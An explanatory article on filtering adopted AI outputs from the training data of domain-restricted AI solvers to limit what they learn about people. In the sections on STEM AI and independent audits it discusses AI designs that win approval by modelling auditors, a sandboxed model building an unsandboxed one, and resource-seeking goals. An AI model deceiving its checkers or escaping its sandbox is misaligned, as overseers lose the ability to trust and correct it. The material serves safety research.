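# Excluding AI-assisted work from training data to keep human selection signals out of domain-restricted AI

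## Why a solver's training data might exclude the outputs people adopted

A domain-restricted solver is an AI system trained to solve problems in one technical field, such as mathematics, programming or chemistry, while learning as little as possible about people. Some AI safety researchers favour such systems because an AI that poorly understands what people want, believe and overlook should also be poor at deceiving them.

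Purely technical training data can still carry information about people. Engineers and scientists now often ask AI tools for several answers, then keep and publish the one they prefer. An AI that later trains on the published work learns partly from what people chose. An adopted output is an AI output that someone chose to keep, use or publish, and a selection signal is the information such choices carry about people's preferences.

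Developers who want to keep the selection signal out can try three filters. They can run a detector that estimates from a work's content whether AI helped make it, check provenance records for how the work was made, or admit only works from before a given date. All three methods make mistakes and discard useful data. Filtering also may not be worthwhile, since a model can learn a good deal about people from work made without AI.

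### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, named a well-known version of the proposal STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those subjects. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network, to check that the model never considers anything outside its "sandbox" of technical problems. Such a model might solve very hard problems but lack the detailed picture of human behaviour it would need to trick anyone well.

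Hubinger's own assessment of STEM AI was mixed. If STEM systems were optimized to the limit, the best-performing ones would probably still pursue goals that put them at odds with people, since gathering resources, for example, helps with almost any goal. A model that stays inside its sandbox could also build a second model that doesn't. A STEM AI would be of little use for making later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. But Hubinger weighed these concerns against the huge economic and medical benefits that a purely technical system could bring on problems like protein folding.

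Training data is the half of this proposal that developers control before the model exists, and later papers rely on it more heavily. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that training a system on a limited dataset for one task might keep its abilities narrow enough for safe use, though it grants that some risk remains. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this a design rule, saying that the critical engineering decisions are about what to leave out.

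Physics already has something close to a domain-restricted solver. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and fluid-like things move, from merging stars to colonies of bacteria. It builds on 15 terabytes of simulation data. Scientists chose which simulations to run, but the results were computed from equations, so human taste had little influence on the data. Many fields have no comparable supply. A model that designs circuits needs examples of circuits, which come mostly from people or the AI tools they use.

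### The argument from independent audits

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the main argument for keeping a solver ignorant of people. A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people want, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant worried most about systems that predict approval. Such a system has learned what looks good to people on a quick inspection, which can differ from what they would want after careful reflection.

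Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a city that asks an advanced AI to design its mass transit system. The planners are not sure that the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the decision to build the AI's design for the real city should depend on whether the AI has a human model. Without one, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good, but an AI that has a human model may produce a design that looks good because it has learned what planners approve of.

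Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and that the planners approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about planners, they might approve only 10 percent of its bad designs. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the AI also has a human model and the planners approve 80 percent of its bad designs, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, even though the planners are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and its checkers' judgement, which makes the check less independent.

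The calculation holds the share of good designs fixed, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. An AI that understands passengers might well design better transit, and if its designs were enough better, an approved one could be safer than an approved design from an AI that doesn't. The argument is strongest where quality has little to do with people, as in a proof or an arithmetic circuit.

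The audit is not fully independent even if the AI knows nothing about people. Suppose the planners spot a flaw in a design, reject it, and have the AI's developers repair the system. After several rounds of this, the surviving version may be the one whose flaws nobody noticed. Kumar and Garrabrant call this pressure outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system optimises against its own model of human judgement, because in-loop pressure acts far more often. They compare a human model to past exam papers. A student who studies only the papers gets better at passing the exam, but the score becomes a worse guide to what the student knows.

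Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about programming errors. A bug that flips the sign of a system's objective does less damage if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human preferences. But avoiding human models has drawbacks. Several leading safety methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, rely on human judgement to train the AI as they are usually formulated. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use.

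### From one design to the next model

Suppose an engineer asks a circuit-design program for a multiplier that takes up little space on a chip. The program returns four working designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The engineer keeps the one that is easiest to read, renames a few signals and posts the file on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Some months later, a developer gathers Verilog from GitHub to train the program's successor. The training data includes the design the engineer kept, but not the other three.

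Each step of this has a real counterpart, though the examples come from different cases. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's general-purpose model Gemini, had proposed a Verilog rewrite of an arithmetic circuit, and that the rewrite was going into one of Google's AI chips. Companies often keep such code private, so many adopted designs never reach a public dataset, but public Verilog does reach new models. For *OpenRTLSet*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 102,000 Verilog modules from openly licensed GitHub repositories to train circuit-writing models. None of the cleaning steps they describe checks whether an AI wrote the code, and one step removes comments, which would include any note disclosing that an AI wrote it.

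*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures for each request and ask for a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) points out that AI outputs also circulate on the web and end up training other developers' models. It treats human-curated AI outputs as a kind of training data distinct from both real data and uncurated AI outputs.

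Kumar and Garrabrant found the outer loop reassuring, but this loop weakens that reassurance. An engineer's rejection of three designs would once have mattered only when somebody rebuilt the program. If the kept designs become training data, that engineer's decisions and those of thousands of others enter the successor's training directly. Ferbach and colleagues show mathematically how the successor can pick up a preference without being trained on the rejected designs.

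The file on GitHub may carry information about people from three sources, and a filter does not affect them all equally.

The engineer's request and edits are one source of information about the engineer. The request for a small circuit shaped the design, and the engineer chose the new signal names. An engineer who wrote the whole circuit by hand would leave similar traces, probably more of them, so removing AI-assisted files does not get rid of this information.

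The selection signal itself is the engineer's choice among the four designs. How much it reveals about the engineer depends on how the designs differed. Here all four worked, so the engineer chose by taste. If only one had worked, the choice would have revealed something about multipliers and almost nothing about engineers. Real choices usually depend on both taste and performance. AlphaEvolve's rewrite had to pass verification before anyone could use it, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calling a circuit that went into its chips "counterintuitive yet efficient". If engineers adopt a design that strikes them as odd, measurements probably influenced them more than taste did.

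The remaining source is the program. Developers commonly tune general-purpose models on human ratings before release, so all four designs may already lean towards what raters liked. The file would contain this information even if the engineer had picked a design at random. Some training sets contain it with no engineer involved. *VeriLadder* (2026) reports that the makers of RTLCoder, a circuit-writing model, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write both the instructions and the code for about 27,000 training examples.

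American copyright law makes similar distinctions. Communications of the ACM's *AI Authorship Revisited* reviews a January 2025 report in which the U.S. Copyright Office considered prompts, the adoption of an output and later human changes as separate grounds for claiming authorship. Creative changes can earn protection, but prompts alone or adoption alone cannot. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's reasoning that, however often a user revises a prompt, the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". A selection signal consists almost entirely of such acceptance, even though it may carry no weight in a copyright claim.

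### Three filters and their errors

Developers already filter training data for other safety reasons, mainly to keep out dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as promising but notes that it is hard to be sure of removing every harmful document from a very large dataset. Selection signals seem even harder to remove. A document about weapons can be recognised by its subject, but an adopted circuit looks like any other circuit, and the rejected alternatives that would show it was chosen are missing. In practice, the filters are therefore meant to remove all AI-assisted artifacts, whether or not anyone adopted them. An AI-assisted artifact is any text, program, proof, design or dataset that an AI wrote or revised, wholly or in part.

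A detector is a program that judges from a work's content alone whether an AI helped to make it. It typically produces a score, and the developer discards files that score above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold removes more AI-assisted work but also more human work. Detectors need no cooperation from authors and can run on any file, however old. However, the content may not hold enough evidence, especially if it is a short circuit with its comments removed.

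A provenance record is information attached to a work about how it was made. It can be a label, a digital signature, a disclosure by the author, or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern that the AI tool places in its output. A record can settle a case that no detector could, but somebody has to supply it and it has to survive copying. The Copyright Office, for instance, requires applicants to disclose AI-generated parts of a work. It cancelled its original registration of Kris Kashtanova's book *Zarya of the Dawn* after a staff member saw a social media post about the book's AI-made images, and Communications of the ACM notes that officials generally cannot identify such works by looking at them. A developer also has to decide what to do with files that have no record, since admitting them lets in undisclosed AI-assisted work and excluding them may leave very little to train on.

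A date cutoff avoids having to judge whether each work was AI-assisted. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so a rule such as "nothing after 2021" excludes the period in which AI-assisted work became common. Some AI-written text could still get in, because smaller amounts existed earlier and file dates can be wrong. The rule also discards every later human discovery.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of human-made works that it wrongly removes, and its miss rate is the share of AI-assisted works that it lets through. For a date cutoff, the false positive rate is the share of human-made works that came after the chosen day, so better engineering can't lower it.

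A developer will care most about the residual share, the share of the filtered training set that is still AI-assisted. It depends on the two error rates and also on how much AI-assisted work there was to begin with. If *a* is the AI-assisted share before filtering, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

residual share = *am* / (*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)).

A filter that misses 20 percent of AI-assisted circuits and wrongly removes 10 percent of human-made ones leaves a larger share of AI-assisted work when the original collection contains more of it. If 300 of 1,000 circuits are AI-assisted, 60 of those remain alongside 630 human-made circuits, so about 9 percent of the training set is AI-assisted. If 800 are AI-assisted, 160 remain alongside 180 human-made ones, and the share is 47 percent.

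Filtering the main corpus also doesn't remove human preferences from post-training, the later tuning on instructions or ratings. A developer who removed every adopted circuit and then tuned the solver on engineers' ratings would reintroduce their preferences.

All three filters leave open whether removing adopted outputs meaningfully limits what a solver learns about people. Even if few adopted outputs remain, those the filter misses might carry more of the selection signal than the average file. The remaining human-made files also carry information about people, since even abstract puzzles, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, reveal something about the motives of whoever set them. Testing the effect of removal would require training one solver with the adopted outputs and another without them, then comparing how well each predicts what people want, approve of or do.

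## Theory: how people's choices among outputs become a training signal

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a successor program can pick up people's preferences without training on the designs they rejected. Their proof uses a simple model in which people choose by a fixed rule and developers keep retraining on the designs people chose. Later papers loosen these assumptions to allow for people who disagree or cheat, and for AI models that train on each other's outputs.

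### One round of choosing and retraining

In the model, a program produces K outputs at random and a person picks one. The developer then trains the next version of the program on the outputs people picked.

Ferbach and colleagues use Luce's choice rule, a formula from mathematical psychology, to model how people choose among outputs. Each output x has a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. The probability that someone picks x from the K outputs on offer is proportional to e^r(x). If e^r(x) is 3 for a readable circuit and 1 for a compact one, a person shown one of each picks the readable one three times out of four.

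Suppose that the next version reproduces exactly the mix of outputs that people picked. Then one round changes the share of x as follows:

new share of x = old share of x × H(x)

H(x) = average of [K × appeal of x / (appeal of x + total appeal of its K − 1 rivals)]

The average is over all the rivals the program might have produced alongside x. Outputs that tend to beat their rivals have an H above 1 and become more common. H never exceeds K, so if people choose among four outputs, no output can become more than four times as common in a single round.

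Suppose a program produces readable and compact circuits equally often, all of them work, and each engineer picks one of two. A quarter of the time both are readable, so the engineer has to pick a readable one. Another quarter of the time both are compact. In the remaining half, the engineer sees one of each and picks the readable one three times out of four. Readable circuits therefore make up 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 percent of the picks, and the next version of the program produces them 62.5 percent of the time. Their share rises to 74.2 percent after a second round, 83.8 percent after a third, and more than 99 percent after eight.

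The training process never uses the rewards or the rejected circuits. The developer only makes the picked files more probable, as in ordinary training. People's preferences still enter the training data because the picked files contain more of what people like than the program's raw output did.

### Where repeated rounds lead

When people choose among a very large number of outputs, H(x) simplifies to the appeal of x divided by the average appeal, so the odds in favour of readable circuits triple in every round. They rise from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1, or shares of 75, 90 and 96.4 percent. The process is slower when the engineer chooses between only two outputs, because at least half the time the two are equally readable.

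This limit links the loop to a familiar post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then tune a model to score highly on it, with a penalty of strength β that keeps the tuned model close to the original. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, for very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t. One round is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1, and three rounds to RLHF with β = 1/3. So a developer who avoids preference tuning, but trains on the product of many rounds of picking, could end up with much the same model as one who used it.

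How fast the preference takes hold depends on how much the outputs differ in appeal. In each round, the average appeal rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of appeal) / (highest appeal).

For the two kinds of circuit, the average appeal starts at 2, the variance is 1 and the highest appeal is 3. By the formula, the average must rise by at least 1/6 in the first round, and it actually rises by 1/4. If all the outputs had the same appeal, the variance would be zero and picking would change nothing.

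Ferbach and colleagues proved that the program's output converges to what the original program would have produced if restricted to the outputs with the highest appeal. Two equally appealing designs keep their original proportions relative to each other. The loop cannot make the program produce something that the original never produced, however much people would have liked it.

These proofs assume that each new version fits its training data perfectly and that tastes never change. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, but Ferbach and colleagues found the same basic pattern in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them, favouring those that an image classifier rated as likely to be aeroplanes. Over ten rounds of retraining, the generator collapsed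 towards producing only aeroplanes. The experiment supports the mathematics of the loop, but it does not show how consistently real people choose.

A developer of a domain-restricted solver can be affected by such a loop without running one. If other companies' programs have already been through several rounds, the outputs people adopted from them reflect the accumulated preference, and a solver trained on those outputs picks it up in a single round of training.

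### Adopted outputs mixed with other data

Few solvers would train on adopted outputs alone. Let s be the share of adopted outputs in the training data, with the rest coming from a fixed reference set, such as human-made circuits. Ferbach and colleagues write the ratio of adopted to reference data as λ, so s = λ/(1 + λ). The update becomes

new share of x = (1 − s) × reference share of x + s × (old share of x × H(x)).

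If a filter removes some of the adopted outputs, s measures only those that remain. It equals the residual share if the remaining AI-assisted work consists entirely of adopted outputs, and is lower otherwise.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that, if the program starts out matching the reference data, its average appeal in every later round exceeds the starting level by at least

s(1 − s)² × (K − 1)/K × (variance of appeal) / (highest appeal),

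with the variance measured on the reference data. When s is small, (1 − s)² is close to 1, so the guaranteed rise is roughly proportional to the leak. Halving a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent roughly halves it. With no leak the guarantee is zero, and so is the actual effect, because the program simply keeps reproducing the reference data.

The formula s(1 − s)² is only a lower bound on how much a solver learns, and a very loose one for large s, so it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate. It peaks at s = 1/3 and falls to zero at s = 1, even though the preferred outputs take over completely at that point. The following table applies both formulas to the readable and compact circuits, with K = 2 and evenly split reference data. The rows for 9 and 47 percent match the residual shares in the earlier example of 1,000 circuits, assuming every AI-assisted circuit that got through was an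 adopted output.

| Adopted share of training data | Guaranteed minimum share of readable circuits | Share at which readable circuits settle |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 9% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| 33% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| 47% | 51.1% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

The peak comes from the method of proof. To guarantee a rise, Ferbach and colleagues need the program's outputs to keep varying in appeal, and they count only the variation that the reference data is certain to provide. The guarantee therefore shrinks as the reference data does. Their long-run bound scales with s(1 − s), which peaks at one half. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) derives another bound for very large K. It scales with s(1 − s^t) after t rounds, which approaches s over many rounds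 and has no peak in the middle.

A developer who wants to keep preferences out needs an upper bound on their effect more than a lower bound. Ferbach and colleagues prove one for small leaks. As long as s is below 1/K, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − Ks) times as common as it is in the reference data. With four outputs to choose from (K = 4), that factor is 1.42 for a 9 percent leak (s = 0.09) and 1.03 for a 1 percent leak. For leaks of 25 percent or more, the formula gives no upper bound, so the preference might take over, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

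Zhao and colleagues found that when s is below the same threshold, 1/K, the program settles at a single mix of outputs regardless of where it started, and a slight change in people's preferences shifts that mix only slightly. They leave open whether the program always settles when s is above the threshold, for ordinary values of K. With no reference data, a tiny change in preferences can completely change the final outputs. If engineers like readable circuits 1 percent more than compact ones, the loop eventually produces only readable circuits, and if they like them 1 percent less, it produces only compact ones.

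So for small leaks, both the floor and the ceiling shrink roughly in proportion to the leak. This is a reasonable theoretical case for imperfect filters, since removing most of the adopted outputs should remove most of their effect on what the solver produces. The argument assumes that the outputs that leak through are typical of adopted outputs.

### People who disagree, cheat or change their minds

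The basic model gives everybody the same reward function. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to each person's liking for each output, to cover differences between people and changes in mood. If adopted outputs are the only training data, the program still converges to the outputs with the highest average appeal, so this random disagreement doesn't keep a solver from learning what people generally prefer.

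Disagreement between groups has a different effect. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) consider two groups with opposed preferences, the first of which makes a fraction q of the choices. If each group strongly dislikes what the other likes, and people choose among many outputs, the first group's favourites eventually make up a share close to q of the program's outputs. For a solver, this may be worse than collapsing to a single style, because the proportions of its outputs then reflect how the population is divided.

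Their experiments suggest that small groups may have much less influence on the outputs. When two simulated groups chose CIFAR-10 pictures equally often, the final mix of classes had an entropy of 1.10, where zero means a single class and 2.30 means that all ten are equally common. The entropy fell to 0.79 at a 40–60 split and to 0.04 at 30–70, about the same as with one group alone. The result that shares follow q therefore depends on a clean separation between preferences, which even this simple experiment didn't provide.

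Some people might also choose dishonestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They prove that the generator still moves towards what honest users want if honest and dishonest users' preferences are positively correlated, but this guarantee fails if the correlation is negative. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, they reversed 20 percent of the preference labels. The generator came to produce mostly the classes that honest users liked least when they chose the reversals to do the most damage, but it still produced a fair number of the favourites when they reversed labels at random.

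Wei and Zhang also tried mixing in real photographs, and were disappointed that the generator moved back towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users preferred. The developer of a domain-restricted solver would want that result, since the aim is to reproduce the reference data without adding anyone's preferences. Adversarial picking is no substitute for a filter, though, because it replaces honest users' preferences with attackers' choices, which are also information about people.

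People's preferences may respond to what AI produces. An engineer who sees readable circuits every day may come to expect them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this by moving people's preferences slightly towards the program's average output after every round. If the program trains only on adopted outputs, an output with a large enough early lead in both production and popularity takes over permanently. With enough reference data, the process instead reaches the same outcome from any starting point. After a lock-in, the final outputs are a poor guide to what people wanted before the loop began, but they may still predict very well what people will approve of now, which is what matters for the independence of an audit.

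### Models that train on each other's outputs

Work on the web comes from many AI models, whose users may want different things. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They defined a model's alignment as the average reward its own users would give its outputs, and found that additional human choices can reduce it. A model can become less aligned when its share of adopted outputs rises.

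In their main image experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 generators with simulated users, one group preferring warm colours and the other cool ones. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half adopted. They then gave the warm-colour generator another 2,000 adopted images, which raised the adopted share of its data from 50 to 60 percent. The extra images brought the generator closer to its users' taste when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic images came from the cool-colour system, but pushed it further away in the setting where it drew most heavily on that system.

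This result makes it harder to infer a solver's exposure from the number of adopted outputs in its data. But lower alignment with one group of users doesn't necessarily mean that the solver has learned less about people. The warm-colour generator became less aligned with its own users because it was learning from the choices of another generator's users. A solver trained on public code would be in a similar position, because its data would include outputs from several AI tools, adopted by many kinds of programmer.

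Zhang and colleagues also offer some reassurance about small leaks. If both models use enough real data, the difference in alignment between a model trained partly on synthetic data and one trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share. The constant of proportionality depends on the models and on how strongly they interact. Its value isn't given, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of a particular residual share. As in the single-model theory, the effect must vanish as the leak does.

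### How much one choice can reveal

A single choice among K outputs can carry at most log₂ K bits about the person who made it, because the choice has only K possible results. A choice between two circuits reveals at most 1 bit, and a choice among four at most 2 bits. An engineer who asks for ten batches of four and keeps one design has chosen among 40, which raises the limit to about 5.3 bits. The limit doesn't cover information in the engineer's request or edits.

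Real choices usually provide much less information than the limit. If everybody always picks the same thing, or the outputs barely differ, another choice reveals almost nothing new. The limit corresponds to the earlier rule that no output can become more than K times as common in a round, since a K-fold increase in probability is a gain of log₂ K bits.

Small amounts of information add up when many people choose in the same way. Suppose an observer knows that engineers prefer one of two kinds of circuit by 3 to 1, and that the program produces both equally often, but doesn't know which kind they prefer. The observer sees only the circuits that engineers kept. Each kept circuit has a 62.5 percent chance of being the preferred kind, so the first one supplies only about 0.05 bits of information about which kind that is. But 80 kept circuits would typically split 50 to 30, and that split is about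 27,000 times more likely if engineers prefer the kind kept 50 times than if they prefer the other.

An observer who can't see the rejected circuits can still make the inference, but needs twice as many examples. Someone who saw both circuits in every pair would typically reach the same confidence after about 37 pairs. In a public dataset with thousands of adopted outputs, hiding the rejected circuits therefore gives little protection.

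The observer needs to know what the program produced before people chose. Otherwise, a surplus of readable circuits could mean that engineers like them or that the program tends to write them. A solver trained on the kept files has no particular need to know which, because either way it learns to produce readable circuits, which engineers approve of. The theory of repeated picking doesn't address whether the solver also learns that people want readability and can apply this elsewhere. That theory tracks only how common each output is, while a human model in the sense that worried Kumar and Garrabrant could include much more general predictions.

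Consistent choices also can't provide more information than the choosers' preferences contain. Once engineers' preference for readable circuits is clear, another thousand choices between readable and compact ones add very little information. Choices about other things, such as naming, layout or the amount of explanation in a proof, would each add something new. A million choices, each among four outputs, carry at most two million bits, or 250 kilobytes. This is tiny compared with a modern training corpus, but it would be enough for a fairly detailed description of what programmers like.

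### When people choose what is correct

Zhao and colleagues note that the reward r(x), which can represent taste, can also represent the judgement of experts in a specialised field. If engineers keep circuits that work and discard those that don't, the loop trains the successor to produce working circuits, which is what the developer of a solver wants. Ferbach and colleagues' convergence result implies that the final program would produce only working circuits, in the same proportions to one another as in the original program's output. Wei and colleagues' version of the model gives the same result, because choice doesn't favour one output over another with the same reward.

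The best theoretical argument for leaving adopted outputs in a solver's training data applies to mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can often show whether an answer is right. People may adopt answers in these fields mostly because they pass such checks. If so, excluding those answers would remove good technical examples but little information about people.

But a correctness check doesn't always reduce the influence of taste. Suppose half the circuits a program produces are incorrect, and the working ones are equally likely to be readable or compact. Each engineer sees two circuits, never keeps an incorrect one, and prefers readable to compact by 3 to 1 when both work. Often only one of the two works, which leaves the engineer no choice of style, so readable circuits make up 54.2 percent of what engineers keep. If 90 percent of the program's circuits work,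 the figure is 60.2 percent. If all of them work, or if software discards the failures before the engineer looks, it is 62.5 percent, as in the original example.

Better programs therefore let people choose more by taste, so adopted outputs from today's strong models may carry more of a selection signal per file than those from the first coding assistants. But engineers who trust a tool may also stop comparing its answers and take the first one.

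Correctness checks can also have side effects. In another of their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded pictures that the classifier recognised confidently, whatever the class. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the proportions of the ten classes became unequal over the rounds because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Tests for code might likewise favour certain styles by accident. Since people write many of those tests, the resulting bias could still carry information about what programmers think to check.

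The signal depends on whether a person chooses among answers that have passed the check. If a program returns the first proof that a proof checker accepts and the user publishes it without seeing another, the user's taste has not influenced which proof was published. If the user reads five accepted proofs and publishes the most elegant, the published proof carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the user's taste. A later reader could not tell from the check alone which of the two published proofs was chosen for its elegance.

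## Field measurements: how much AI-assisted work there is and how far people chose it

How much the theory of repeated picking matters in practice depends on the share of a training set that AI helped to make and how selective people were about that material. Researchers have good estimates of the share for the public web, and rougher ones for code and scientific papers. Selectivity is harder to measure because most rejected outputs disappear. Software projects are the main exception, since many keep a public record of the changes they turned down.

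### AI text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough estimate for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026, in Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use to train language models. They estimated how many of the pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that a language model had written or revised.

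In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained AI text. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. On .com addresses the share was 29.5 percent, but it was only about 6 percent on .edu and .gov addresses, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies. A solver trained mainly on university pages would therefore be exposed to much less AI text than one trained on pages in general.

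These figures are not simply the share of pages that a detector flagged. If *p* is the true share of AI-assisted pages, *m* the detector's miss rate and *f* its false positive rate, then

share flagged = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

To find *f*, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text, and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language, although they had set it to flag only 1 percent of human text in benchmark collections. To find *m*, they used collections of known AI text, where the detector missed about 27.5 percent of the fully AI-generated English text. If it flagged 30 percent of some group of English pages, the formula would give (0.30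 − 0.045) / (1 − 0.275 − 0.045), or 37.5 percent. The full model makes this kind of correction separately for many groups of pages, adds a second detector for pages containing English, and includes the uncertainty about the error rates in the final estimate.

The miss rate is the weak point of the 24 percent estimate. Nobody knows which recent web pages are AI-assisted, so the estimate is based on the assumption that the detectors do roughly as well on them as on the benchmark texts. If newer AI writing is harder to spot, the true share is higher than 24 percent. The two detectors also tended to miss the same texts, which lowers the estimate further.

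### Links as a trace of choice

Visokay and colleagues also sorted pages into six tiers by PageRank, which scores domains higher when many well-linked domains link to them. On the most linked domains, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changed the gap. The two least linked tiers hold about 70 percent of pages and account for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

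People usually link to a site because they think it's worth pointing to, so link rank reflects human choice. AI text is most common on sites that few people link to, and their owners may have published much of it with hardly any selection. The two lowest tiers include a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The owner of such a business may well post an AI tool's first draft of a price page without asking for another. This is a guess, because Common Crawl doesn't record how many drafts anyone read.

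Well-linked sites are more likely to have editors who reject several drafts for each one they publish, so each of their AI-assisted pages could carry more of a selection signal. There are few such pages, though. The top tier holds 2.7 percent of all pages and, by the figures above, a little over 1 percent of the AI-assisted ones.

Link rank is a crude measure of selection, though. It applies to a whole domain, so an unread page on WordPress.org ranks as high as the front page. People also link to the European Union's site for reasons unrelated to how its staff draft their pages. So the low figure for well-linked sites doesn't show that readers rejected AI text.

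### Code changes that people accepted or refused

Programmers usually propose changes to a GitHub project by opening a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers either merge into the code or close. In public projects, both outcomes stay visible. Coding agents, AI programs that can write and submit whole changes, now produce many of these requests.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to code that configures servers, networks and access rights. Requests with signs of an AI agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, or 23 percent of that month's total. Amplifying's tracker, *Agent Trends*, found agent marks on 21 percent of the public pull requests it had sampled by the end of October 2026. Both figures are minimums, because suggestions that programmers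 accept inside a code editor leave no explicit trace (*Agentic Much?*, 2026).

Acceptance rates limit how strongly the maintainers can select. If maintainers merge a share *a* of the proposed changes, a kind of change can be at most 1/*a* times as common among merged changes as among proposed ones. For someone who picks one output from four, the limit is 4.

Barrak and colleagues give separate rates for "disclosed" agents, which opened or signed the request, and "silent" ones, which left traces only in the edits a developer submitted. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, followed 567 requests made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) breaks acceptance down by task. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied fixes meant to make software run faster.

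| Proposed changes | Share merged | Limit on selection (1/*a*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infrastructure code, silent agents (Barrak and colleagues) | 87.4% | 1.14 |
| Claude Code, all tasks (Watanabe and colleagues) | 83.8% | 1.19 |
| Documentation (*Comparing AI Coding Agents*) | 82.1% | 1.22 |
| Infrastructure code, disclosed agents (Barrak and colleagues) | 76.3% | 1.31 |
| New features (*Comparing AI Coding Agents*) | 66.1% | 1.51 |
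| Performance fixes (Qi and colleagues) | 57% | 1.75 |

By this measure, merging is a weak filter. Merge rates also depend heavily on which projects researchers sample. GitHub Copilot's rate is 45 percent in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 55 percent in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) and 68 percent in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*.

The limit covers only the maintainers' decision, and a developer may have made a stricter one earlier. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged 86.6 percent of Copilot's pull requests when a developer submitted the agent's work, but 70.3 percent when the agent opened the request itself. The developers may have already discarded the worst attempts or given Copilot easier tasks, or maintainers may trust people they know. Any discarded attempts never reached GitHub.

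### What maintainers went by

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. They would have refused about half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so newer agents may do better.

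To adjust for inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged years before, without saying who wrote what. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. This may be partly because they were working without their usual automated checks. But METR also sees a degree of subjectivity in the final decision, so a single merge is a noisy sign of what maintainers in general like.

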